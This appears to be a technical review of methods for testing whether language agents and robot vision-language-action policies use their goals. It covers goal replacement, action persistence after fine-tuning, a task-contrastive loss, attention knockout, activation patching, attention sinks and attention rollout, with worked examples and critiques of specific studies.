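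More importantly, the placeholder test measures willingness to act without a known goal. An agent could press "buy" every time the task is "xxxx" and still buy the right product when someone names it. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring goal use in another experiment, where they ran full episodes from the start with damaged task descriptions and no chance to ask questions. In ScienceWorld, where the damage removed details such as which result belongs to which box, GPT-5.6-Sol's success fell from 84.0 to 35.3 percent, so it had been using those details. In ALFWorld, where "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", success hardly changed (94.7 to 94.0 percent), because the keywords still contained the information needed for the task.

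When the agents could ask about the damaged descriptions, they asked nothing in 82.2 percent of episodes. Allowing GPT-5.6-Sol to ask raised its success in ScienceWorld only to 52.0 percent.

### Swapping in another goal

Goal replacement is the most direct test of goal use. Both goals can be ordinary ones, which avoids the strangeness of an empty prompt.

Removing SmolVLA's instruction affected it much more than replacing it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept LIBERO-Object scenes fixed and asked six robot policies for a different object from the usual one. They recorded where the gripper first closed, so that they could identify the robot's choice even if its grasp was clumsy. SmolVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA mostly went to the place that belonged to the scene's original task. On similar tasks, Grant and colleagues had found that SmolVLA failed every time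 without an instruction, though the two teams may have used different trained versions. SmolVLA probably needs a normal-looking prompt to function but takes little from it about which object to pick up. Blanking the instruction, without also replacing it, would have made SmolVLA seem completely dependent on what the instruction said.

The other three policies, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, responded to the new request, but they went to where the requested object had been during training instead of where it was now. They clearly use the goal to some extent, but they still fail. Swapping the goal shows that it changes the action, but a separate check is needed to show whether the new action is correct.

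Scoring only success on the original task can hide this difference. When Grant and colleagues named a wrong object in the instruction, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60 to 90 percent of trials on LIBERO-Object, but in only 4 to 10 percent on LIBERO-Goal. The low LIBERO-Goal rate shows that the wrong word mattered, but the robot may have gone for the named object or moved aimlessly. Negated instructions are even harder to score. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 completed it in 29 of 30 trials, perhaps because it had rarely or never seen negated instructions in training.

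Liu and colleagues built 458 pairs of original and replacement tasks, and replayed the environment to confirm that each replacement task was still achievable. They use "source-action persistence" to mean the rate at which a model repeats the recorded action even though the replacement task rules it out.

They tracked this measure while fine-tuning seven language models on recorded episodes for 800 updates. They also tracked attention per task token, using the same 500 prompts and responses per environment at every checkpoint so that changes in length or content couldn't distort the comparison. Attention to the task fell overall, and attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, more than half of the attention heads attended less to the task after fine-tuning than before.

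Persistence rose over the same 800 updates in all combinations but one. For Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld it rose from 0.6 to 14.3 percent, and for Ministral-8B from 6.0 to 55.0 percent. The exception was Qwen3-4B in WebShop, where it fell from 10.0 to 8.6 percent. Training on all three environments together did not remove the effect, nor did training on responses that restated the task before acting.

Does this mean that training made the models less sensitive to their tasks, as Liu and colleagues conclude? Persistence counts one action under one goal, whereas goal use is a difference between two goals. For any single action $a$,

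$$U(h; g, g') \ge \big|\pi(a \mid h, g) - \pi(a \mid h, g')\big|.$$

Suppose an untrained model chooses the recorded action 10 percent of the time under the original task and 1 percent under the replacement, and that after training the figures are 80 and 15 percent. Persistence, the rate under the replacement, has risen fifteenfold, but the gap between the two rates has grown from 9 to 65 points. A model that is learning to imitate recorded actions should produce them more often, including sometimes under the replacement task. Persistence is also understated for the untrained models, because a response in the wrong format counts as not persisting. Measuring from update 20, after the models have had some practice with the format, reduces the rise in persistence for Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld only a little, to 10.8 points.

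So rising persistence shows that the trained models more often repeat the old action after the task changes, which is a worrying mistake. To show that they use the goal less, we would also need to know how often they choose that action under the original task. After the mixed training, Qwen3-8B persisted with the old action in 11.4 percent of WebShop responses but chose a verified step towards the new task in 77.8 percent, so it was using its task most of the time.

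### A loss that compares two tasks

To make the task matter during fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary loss. For each training example they compute the average prediction loss of the recorded response twice, once under the original task ($L_{\text{src}}$) and once under a similar but different task ($L_{\text{rep}}$), with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The ratio

$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\text{src}} + 10^{-5}}$$

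is high if the response is much harder to predict under the wrong task. They compute the same ratio, $\rho_0$, with a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and penalise any fall below it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.3 \cdot \text{mean}\,\max(0,\ \log \rho_0 - \log \rho).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Suppose the losses on a response start at 1.0 with the original task and 1.2 with the wrong task, a ratio of 1.2. Fine-tuning lowers them to 0.20 and 0.21. The model now predicts the response very well, but almost as well with the wrong task as with the original, and the ratio has dropped to 1.05. The penalty for this example is $\log(1.2/1.05) \approx 0.13$ before weighting. There is no penalty if the ratio stays at 1.2 or above.

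Liu and colleagues call the method Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, or TPNLL. They tested it on task types the models had not trained on. Average success across the three environments rose from 42.5 to 47.6 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1 to 52.6 for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8 to 40.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence is strongest in ScienceWorld, where Qwen3-8B went from 25.4 to 32.3 percent and the three training runs for each method differed by only about a point. In ALFWorld, the same model's gain from 54.9 to 59.4 percent is about the size of the variation between runs.

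When the second task was chosen at random instead of for its similarity to the first, success in ScienceWorld was 24.7 percent, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. A recorded response about heating water is already unlikely if the task is to identify an animal, so a model can pass that comparison without using the details of the task.

TPNLL also lowered persistence and raised attention to the task tokens. In a version for reinforcement learning with Qwen3-4B, final persistence was 28.4 percent instead of 34.8 percent in WebShop, and 8.6 percent instead of 12.6 percent in ALFWorld. The models still often repeat the old action. One reason may be that the loss averages over every token of the response, including the reasoning. A model can reduce part of the penalty by making its description of the task depend on the prompt, without making its action depend on the prompt as much.

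### Is attention the cause?

During fine-tuning, attention to the task fell and persistence rose. With TPNLL, attention was higher and persistence lower than without it. Models may persist because they attend less to the task, but these correlations don't establish that.

Over 800 updates, though, many things change steadily. The training loss falls, the model becomes surer of its answers, and attention to the observation rises. Persistence would correlate with any of them. TPNLL doesn't isolate attention either. Like Yang and Zhang's penalty for Decision Transformers, it changes the training objective, and that change may cause both the higher attention and the lower persistence. Liu and colleagues call the association "descriptive" in an appendix and note that they measured attention and persistence on separate cases.

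If falling attention were the main cause, persistence should tend to rise more in models where the fall is more widespread. The study's ALFWorld figures allow a rough comparison.

| Model | Heads with less attention to the task | Persistence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 61.2% | 6.0% → 55.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6% | 1.2% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.9% | 1.0% → 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 1.1% → 15.3% |
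| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9% | 2.6% → 42.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0% | 1.4% → 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.7% | 0.6% → 14.3% |

Models in which attention declines in a larger proportion of heads tend to show a smaller rise in persistence (rank correlation about −0.6), the opposite of what the causal explanation predicts. Ministral-8B has the smallest proportion and by far the largest rise, while Qwen3-8B has the largest proportion and the smallest rise. Seven models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and the proportion doesn't measure how far attention fell in each head or whether those heads matter, but the table doesn't support the causal explanation.

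A better test would change only attention. One could take a fully trained model, restore the attention its heads gave the task before training, and count how often it still repeats the old action. If restoring attention made it repeat the action less often, attention would be at least part of the cause.

### Knocking out attention to the goal

Attention knockout changes attention directly, though only downwards. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to study how language models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". To stop token $r$ from reading token $c$ in a given layer, they changed the entry for that connection in every head's attention mask, as a causal mask does for later tokens:

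$$M_{rc} = -\infty.$$

Blocking the last token from reading the subject of the sentence across several middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking it from reading the remaining words had its largest effect in earlier layers, where the probability fell by 35 to 45 percent. The method can therefore show which words information comes from and in which layers it moves.

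An attention knockout shows whether an agent's action stays the same when certain tokens can't attend to the goal. The goal stays in the prompt, and other tokens can still attend to it. For example, *VLA-Trace* (2026) describes a protocol for robot policies that blocks only the attention from action tokens to language tokens.

Blocking a head's attention to the goal also increases its other attention weights, because each row of weights must still sum to one. If the head gives the goal 20 percent of its attention, blocking multiplies the other weights by 1.25. If it gives the goal 90 percent, blocking multiplies them by 10, and tokens that normally receive very little weight contribute heavily to the head's output. Blocking therefore causes the most disturbance in the heads that attend most to the goal, whatever the goal's value vectors contain. Blocking some other group of tokens with the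 same total weight would be a useful control.

A knockout that has no effect can also be misleading. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that when a model named an object in a photograph, the last token normally took the object's identity directly from the image tokens. When they replaced the text tokens' activations with those from a run with a different image, the model still named the object in the original image in 96.7 percent of cases. Yet accuracy did not fall when they blocked the last token from reading the image tokens, because the text tokens had also picked up the object's identity and the model used them instead.

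As Salazar and colleagues put it, knockouts can show what a model could do rather than what it normally does. Similarly, an agent might read its goal directly from the instruction on every ordinary run, yet knocking out that connection might change nothing because other tokens hold a copy. Partial backups are also common in language models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites work in which other components made up for about 70 percent of the effect of a disabled one.

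### Patching activations

Activation patching replaces the activations in part of the network with those it would have had under another goal. For example, with a red cup and a blue cup on the table, a researcher runs the policy with "pick up the red cup" and saves its activations. They then run it with "pick up the blue cup", but overwrite the activations at one chosen place with the ones saved from that place. If the arm now goes to the red cup, the saved activations carried enough information to redirect it.

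Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying changes what the experiment tests. Copying activations from the correct run into a corrupted run (denoising) shows which are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the correct run (noising) shows which are *necessary* to maintain it. For example, two heads might both bring the word "red" to the action tokens, where either is enough. Noising one head changes nothing because the other still works, so neither looks important, even though denoising either one restores the right action. If the policy needs both heads, noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one does nothing.

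The corrupted run needs a plausible input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the important words, and replacing them with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as replacement did. In a smaller model, noise made a head that normally helps with the task seem harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement because noise may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the missing fact. For an agent, that means patching between two real goals rather than between a goal and a blank.

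Even then, the patched network can end up in a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from its centre. This is harmless if later layers don't respond to the difference. But it can switch on parts of the network that are normally dormant, and these may produce the behaviour that the researcher was hoping to find.

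Where activations are patched also limits what the patch can show. Grant, Zhao and Wang recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into runs with a different scene and instruction. Excluding near-ties, the robot's movements were closer to the recorded task than to the requested one 99.6 percent of the time. They conclude that the policy stores motor programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. In 50 trials with a real robot arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the object's old position every time.

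But the patch overwrote all 50 action tokens, at every step, in layers 16 and 17, the last two of the 18 layers in the part that generates movements. Almost all that remains after these layers is the conversion into movements. Copying activations there is therefore close to replaying the recorded movements, which would go to the old position whatever information the policy has about objects. In a run without the patch, the real arm went to the object's new position.

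### Five ways to corrupt a robot's instruction

The October 2026 study *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* used patching to find which changes in wording affect a policy. It tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 using 10,000 moments from recordings of ten long LIBERO tasks. It corrupted the instruction in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym or a more general term ("apple" becomes "fruit"), reversing a direction ("left" becomes "right"), naming an object that isn't in the scene, and deleting the whole instruction.

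For each layer $\ell$ of the part that generates the movements, the effect of a patch is

$$\mathcal{M}(\text{corrupted run with clean activations at } \ell) - \mathcal{M}(\text{corrupted run}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the error of the prediction compared with the original demonstration. Exact patching needs an extra run for every layer and position. To save computation, most of the results come from attribution patching, which estimates the effect by multiplying the difference between clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the error.

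Both policies responded weakly to synonyms, general terms and absent objects. They responded strongly to an empty instruction and most strongly to reversed directions, mainly in early layers. For GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. π0.5 reacted somewhat more to changes in verbs, and GR00T N1.7 to changes in nouns.

A weak response to synonyms is desirable, since the task is the same. A weak response to absent objects is more troubling, because it suggests that the noun has little influence when the scene offers a familiar target. However, no correct action exists for an object that isn't there, and doing the usual task may be as reasonable as anything else. By contrast, if the scene has a left plate and a right plate, changing "left" to "right" produces a different request that the robot can carry out. This corruption is the closest of the five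 to the table with two cups, so a policy that uses its instructions should respond to it strongly.

The attribution patching estimates are more trustworthy for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5. On the layers where the study also ran exact patching, the two methods correlated at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but at only 0.09 for π0.5. For π0.5 with reversed directions, attribution patching gave the largest positive effect of any corruption, while exact patching gave a negative effect. By the formula above, a negative value means that restoring the clean activations brought the movement closer to the demonstration, as it should if the policy had been using the direction. The exact results therefore still show that the direction influences π0.5, but the ranking of corruptions and layers for this policy is uncertain.

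The error is always measured against the original demonstration, so it can't show whether either policy understood the changed request. A robot that hears "right" and correctly reaches for the right-hand plate departs from the demonstration, but so does a robot confused by the unexpected word. Comparing the predicted movement with a demonstration of the reversed request would distinguish these cases.

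## Can goal tokens get much attention and matter little?

A goal token can take up most of a head's attention and still hardly affect the action. Each token contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. A token with a weight of only 0.05 but a value vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.2, which is more than three times as long.

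A long contribution does not help the network choose between goals if it is the same for every goal. Suppose an instruction token has the value vector (3, 0.2) when the user asks for the red cup and (3, −0.2) when the user asks for the blue one, and a head gives it a weight of 0.4 both times. The head adds (1.2, 0.08) for red and (1.2, −0.08) for blue. Both contributions have a length of about 1.2, but they differ by only 0.16. The rest is constant, and a fixed bias could have supplied it. Suppose a second head gives the token a weight of only 0.05 but computes the value vectors (0, 4) and (0, −4) from it. Its contributions have a length of only 0.2, but they differ by 0.4.

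For one head and two goals $g$ and $g'$, the relevant quantity is therefore the difference

$$\Delta_i(g, g') = \sum_{j \in G} \big[\alpha_{ij}(g)\, v_j(g) - \alpha_{ij}(g')\, v_j(g')\big].$$

If neither the weights nor the value vectors change with the goal, $\Delta_i$ is zero, even when the goal share is large. A value vector that never changes can still carry information about the goal if the weight on it changes. Unlike an attention score, $\Delta_i$ requires a run with each goal.

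### Where unused attention goes

Attention sinks are the best-known example of tokens that get large attention weights but have little effect. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) recounts an early case in BERT, an early transformer for text. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that BERT placed very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights did not affect its predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator as a "no-op", adding nothing when it finds nothing in the text to pass on.

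The name "attention sink" comes from later work on StreamingLLM, a method for processing very long texts. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that StreamingLLM's developers saw large language models attend disproportionately to the first tokens of a text. By keeping those tokens' keys and values in memory, they could run a model on texts of unlimited length without retraining it. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* cites measurements by Gu and colleagues in which the first token received an average of more than 30 percent of the attention in over 90 percent of the heads of several language models.

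The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so the head cannot attend to nothing. If a head that passes on colour words processes a text that has none, spreading its attention evenly would add the average of many irrelevant value vectors, whereas placing nearly all of it on a token with a very short value vector adds almost nothing. Gu and colleagues report that the sink's key gets extra attention score and its value vector is small, which fits this account. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the pattern is useful because repeated averaging in a deep network with a long context makes the tokens' vectors more and more alike, and heads that mostly attend to a sink slow this down.

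However, some tokens that get unexpectedly high attention do play a role in the computation. In image transformers, Darcet and colleagues found that the network used some uninformative background patches for internal computations. The vectors at these patches were unusually long. Adding spare tokens called registers to the input made the effect disappear.

An attention sink could also form on a goal token. In a Decision Transformer, the first token of the window is a return token, and a language agent's prompt may open with the task. If a sink forms there, the goal tokens' share of attention includes attention that wasn't needed elsewhere.

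Some designs give heads another place to put this attention. Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *ReLIC*, trained an agent to find objects in unfamiliar houses using a memory of up to 64,000 steps. Successive camera images are nearly identical, so there is often nothing new to read. They therefore added learned key and value vectors, which belong to no input token, to every attention layer. In the simplest case, a single extra key always has a score of zero and its value vector is zero. The weight on input token $j$, with score $s_j$, is then

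$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

If three input tokens all have a score of −3, an ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 33 percent. With the extra key, each gets about 4 percent, and the remaining 87 percent goes to the extra key, where it has no effect. Elawady and colleagues report that the learned vectors stabilised training and that the agent needed them to learn from its long history, though they made up only 0.046 percent of its 4.5 million parameters. In such a network, a low share of attention on the goal tokens is easier to interpret, because attention that isn't needed no longer has to go to the input tokens. Researchers still have to specify whether the total used to calculate that share includes attention to the extra vectors.

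In an ordinary network, leaving out the sink and rescaling the remaining weights can change the goal tokens' enrichment severalfold, but it doesn't remove all of the sink's influence. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) examined vision-language models in which the sink's key is the same for every input. In these models, the keys of image and question tokens have components along that key's direction, which affect how much attention each token gets relative to the others.

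Suppose a query has a scaled component of 6 along the sink's direction, which gives the sink a high score. If an instruction token's key has a component of 0.2 in that direction and an image token's key has −0.1, the instruction token's score rises by 1.2 and the image token's falls by 0.6. The difference of 1.8 multiplies the ratio of the instruction token's weight to the image token's by $e^{1.8}$, or about six. Removing the sink from the softmax sum doesn't change that ratio. *Beyond the Sink Token* shows that shrinking these components changes how attention divides between the image and the question.

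### Measuring the length of what a token adds

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed replacing the attention weight with the length of the vector that the token actually adds:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O.$$

Here $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ maps it from the head back into the residual stream. They compared this measure with plain attention weights in BERT, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Special tokens and punctuation had very large weights but contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to get the shortest vectors from it. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

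This corrects the inflated scores of sinks, but it often changes the relative scores of ordinary words much less. The length of $f(x)$ within a head typically varied by about 22 percent around its mean. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to rarity. In a robot's instruction, the correction might therefore raise the score of "ketchup" a little relative to that of "the".

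A token's contribution should be estimated by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its value vector, not the length of its residual-stream vector. In π0.5, the beginning-of-sequence marker has a residual vector whose largest entry is over a thousand times the median entry, yet its value vector is shorter than those of typical image and language tokens in every layer. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* reports that in the second layer, the marker receives 78.0 percent of the action tokens' attention, the language tokens 11.2 percent and the image tokens 1.2 percent. The marker's value vector has a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 6.19 for language and 12.50 for images. Multiplying attention by length gives about 0.57 for the marker, and up to roughly 0.69 for language and 0.15 for images if the vectors within each group point the same way. The marker may therefore add slightly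 less than the language tokens, despite receiving seven times as much attention.

But a length has no direction, so the measure misses cancellation. If two instruction tokens add (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each contribution has length 1, but they sum to zero. The measure also can't distinguish a constant contribution from one that depends on the goal. In the example with the cups, it would rank the head with a contribution of 1.2 far above the one with a contribution of 0.2, although the second head's output changes more when the colour changes. And it doesn't show how strongly later layers respond to what the token added.

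Two action tokens in π0.5 add a lot to a layer's output but have little effect on the robot's success. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call these tokens, the first and last in a chunk of movements, "radial action sinks" because the other action tokens attend to them so much. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* found that they don't behave like sinks. Their value vectors have normal lengths, and each adds about 1.5 times as much to the layer's output as the average action token. Yet blocking attention to both barely affected success on five simulated kitchen tasks. Replacing their value vectors with vectors of the same length from another observation lowered success by 3 to 7 points, while doing the same to two other action tokens near the start of the chunk lowered it by 25 to 28 points. Part of this gap may arise because the robot carries out only the first five movements before predicting again,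 so it never makes the last one.

### A marker that changes the action without carrying the goal

The beginning marker in π0.5 is also useful for comparing tests. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* altered it in three ways. The first set the marker's value vector to zero but kept the attention on it. The second blocked attention to the marker, which raised the weights of the other tokens. The third kept the attention but replaced the marker's value vector with the one from another run. The table gives the typical change in the predicted movements and the number of successes in 250 episodes.

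| Change to the marker | Median change in movements | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Value vector set to zero | 0.238 | 140 |
| Attention blocked | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value vector from another run | 0.003 | 107 |

By comparison, two ordinary runs that start from different random noise differ by about 0.33. Setting the marker's value vector to zero therefore changes the movements a good deal, even though that vector is short. Replacing it with one from another run changes almost nothing. In the success-rate measurements, the replacement came from a different *task*, so the marker evidently contained little or nothing about the instruction. It could have contained such information, because π0.5 has no causal mask among the image and instruction tokens, so the marker could attend to the whole instruction.

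This marker supplies the same constant whatever the goal is. It still gets much attention, and deleting its contribution changes the action, so someone who counted it as a goal token might mistake these findings for evidence that the policy relies on its goal. Only the replacement can show that the contribution stays the same when the goal changes, because it compares two real inputs, as the definition of goal use requires.

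Removing the constant also improved the policy by 13.2 points. In a repeat run, the gain was 6.0 points, and episodes that succeeded both with and without the constant took 443 steps with it and 393 without it. The reason is unknown. At least in this network, the sink affects the policy but isn't clearly useful.

### Is language attention redundant in π0.5?

Policies such as π0.5 predict a chunk of movements, and the robot carries out some of them before the policy predicts a new chunk from fresh camera images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used attention to help find the best number to carry out, called the execution horizon. In a version that predicts 50 movements, they noticed that attention was concentrated on the first of 200 language tokens, in every layer and at every denoising step. They took this token to be an attention sink with little meaning.

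In π0.5, the text token that gets so much attention is probably a beginning marker rather than a word. According to *VLA-Trace*, the model's text input consists of this marker, the instruction and a newline, and 28 to 45 percent of attention goes to the marker. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* places the marker before the images instead, so the papers may describe different versions of π0.5. A plot that labels attention to the marker "language" greatly exaggerates the attention to the instruction.

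Wang and colleagues tested whether the action depends on the language tokens by blocking the action tokens from attending to them and rescaling the remaining attention weights. In a milder test, they moved half of the language attention to other tokens. They used two networks, one that predicts 10 movements at a time and one that predicts 50. With both, the robot carried out 10 movements before predicting again. The table gives the paper's success rates in percent. LIBERO-10 is the suite of long tasks.

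| Network and change | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, unchanged | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 90.4 |
| 10 steps, language masked | 97.7 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 91.3 |
| 10 steps, half moved | 98.5 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 90.7 |
| 50 steps, unchanged | 91.2 | 94.9 | 97.1 | 92.7 |
| 50 steps, language masked | 92.8 | 93.7 | 81.7 | 79.6 |
| 50 steps, half moved | 94.8 | 96.7 | 89.6 | 92.1 |

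Wang and colleagues describe the losses as generally minor and conclude that attention to language is "largely redundant" once the policy is running. The 10-step network's results fit this conclusion. Each figure comes from about 750 episodes, so a fall from 97.2 to 96.1 percent could easily be chance. The 50-step network's results do not fit it, because masking lowered success by 13.1 points on LIBERO-10 and by 15.4 points on LIBERO-Goal, from 97.1 to 81.7 percent.

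The exact size of these losses is uncertain because the paper almost certainly misprints the "unchanged" row for 50 steps. Its main results give the same four success rates and standard deviations for this network and execution horizon, but in different columns: 94.9 percent on Spatial, 97.1 on Object, 92.7 on Goal and 91.2 on LIBERO-10. If only the "unchanged" row is misaligned, masking lowered the success rate on LIBERO-Goal from 92.7 to 81.7 percent. If the rows below it are misaligned too, the rate fell to 79.6 percent. Either way, the loss is at least 11 points, far more than chance would produce.

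The correction matters more for the experiment that moved half of the attention. In the printed table, this change raised the 50-step network's success from 91.2 to 94.8 percent on Spatial and from 94.9 to 96.7 percent on Object. Wang and colleagues cite these gains as further evidence of redundancy. If only the "unchanged" row is wrong, success instead fell by 0.1 points on Spatial, 0.4 on Object and 3.1 on LIBERO-Goal.

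Real gains from moving attention away from language would not have shown that the instruction was redundant either. Suppose language gets 30 percent of the attention, with 25 points on the marker and 5 on the words. Moving half of it takes 12.5 points from the marker and only 2.5 from the words, so the action tokens can still read the words. In the repeat run of *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, halving the marker's value vector alone raised success by 5.6 points. Such gains might therefore come from weakening the marker's constant contribution.

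### What the mask removes and what it leaves

Most of the table is also weak evidence about whether the policy uses its instruction, because the scenes in every suite but LIBERO-Goal largely reveal the task. On LIBERO-Goal, the two networks still succeeded in 96.1 and 81.7 percent of trials with language masked, far above the one in ten expected without instructions, so the instruction must have reached them some other way. Image tokens can carry information from the instruction to the action tokens, and the mask does not block this route. *VLA-Trace* tested both connections in π0.5. Success on LIBERO-Goal was 96.5 percent when action tokens could not attend to the text, but 11.5 percent when image and text tokens could not attend to each other. Wang and colleagues explain their results the same way, so their claim is about the action tokens' direct attention to language. Even a perfect score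 under the mask would not mean that the policy ignores its instruction.

The mask also removes more than the instruction, which makes the 50-step losses hard to interpret. *VLA-Trace* blocked different parts of the text separately. On LIBERO-10, success fell from 93.5 percent to 86.0 percent without the instruction words, 57.5 percent without the beginning marker and newline, and 39.0 percent without any text. Blocking the two formatting tokens did far more damage than blocking the words, perhaps because the action depended on a constant from the beginning marker or because the newline held a summary of the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, none of the three changes lowered success.

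The 50-step network's losses in Wang and colleagues' experiment could have either cause. Blocking the words and the markers separately in that network would help to tell the two causes apart and to explain why the two studies disagree about LIBERO-10. Masking all the text lowered the score by 54.5 points in *VLA-Trace*, while Wang and colleagues' 10-step network did slightly better without the text (91.3 percent, up from 90.4). Both studies tested versions of π0.5 that predict ten movements, but the versions may differ in their training or in what the text contains.

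Attention to the instruction can influence a robot's actions even when blocking it leaves the success rate intact. Zhang and colleagues blocked the action tokens' direct attention to the instruction in π0.5, and the robot still reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes. When they moved the requested object to a new place, the unmodified policy reached it in 29 of 200 episodes, and the blocked policy reached it in 64. Blocking also nearly halved the number of times the gripper closed at the object's old position. Direct attention to the instruction had been pulling the arm towards where the object stood during training. That was the correct place in the original scenes, so removing the pull made no visible difference there.

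## By which routes does a goal reach the action?

An agent can depend heavily on a goal that its action tokens barely attend to, if the goal reaches them through other tokens. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5's image tokens carry the instruction to the action tokens.

### A goal that arrives through the state

A small example network has three tokens (goal, state and action) and two attention layers with one head each. In layer one, the state token attends to the goal token and itself with weight 0.5 each, while the goal and action tokens attend only to themselves. In layer two, the action token attends to the goal token with weight 0.01, the state token with weight 0.9 and itself with weight 0.09.

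Someone who looks only at the action token in layer two will report a goal share of 1 percent. But by then, half of what the state token took in came from the goal. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.46.$$

This ignores the residual connection. Suppose that half of each token's new vector comes from its old one and half from attention. The action token's weights in layer two are then 0.005 for the goal, 0.45 for the state and 0.545 for itself, and the state's weight on the goal in layer one is 0.25:

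$$0.005 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0.25 + 0.545 \times 0 \approx 0.12.$$

The last term is zero because the action token attended only to itself in layer one. Both results are far above 1 percent, but they differ by a factor of four solely because of an assumption about the residual connection.

Token order and the attention mask determine which indirect routes exist. In a Decision Transformer, the latest return token comes directly before the state token that predicts the action. No token in between can pass the return on, so it can affect the action only if the state token attends to it in some layer. Older returns have many more routes, because all later state and action tokens can attend to them, and the latest state token can attend to those later tokens. The returns in a window are nearly the same, so the target can reach the action by these routes even if the latest state token gives every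 return token little weight.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, turned this kind of calculation into a general method called attention rollout. They average each layer's attention weights over its heads, mix the resulting matrix $W^{(l)}$ equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the layers together:

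$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(2)} A^{(1)}.$$

Each entry of $R$ adds up all the paths from one input token to one final token. In the small network, the entry for the action and the goal is 0.12.

Their other method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow that could run from the action token back to each input. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that use the same pipe split its capacity. In the example, the direct path carries 0.005 and the path through the state carries 0.25, the smaller of 0.45 and 0.25. The goal's flow is the sum of the two, 0.255, which is about twice its rollout score. The flows to the three inputs add up to 1.25 rather than 1, so they are not shares of a whole.

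Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular to agree with "key". They ranked the words by how much the probability of the right answer changed when a placeholder replaced each one, then compared this ranking with the rankings by raw attention, rollout and flow. For the final layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. However, raw attention in the first layer had a correlation of 0.69, so rollout was only slightly better than raw attention from that layer. In a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, which are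 too low for any of the three methods to be useful.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that these tests lacked a benchmark that defines importance independently of the network, and that they made no comparison with other relevance methods. For goal use, the missing comparison matters more, because gradients and occlusion are readily available alternatives. An independent benchmark is less important here because goal use concerns what the network itself does with a token.

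Rollout also favours early tokens in networks with a causal mask. Suppose three tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and all earlier tokens. In one layer, the third token gives the first a weight of 1/3. Multiplying two such layers, without the residual connection, raises this to 11/18, or 61 percent. A task description at the start of a prompt would therefore get a high rollout score even if no head treated it differently from other text. Abnar and Zuidema used a network without a causal mask. For networks with one, they advise correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying their methods.

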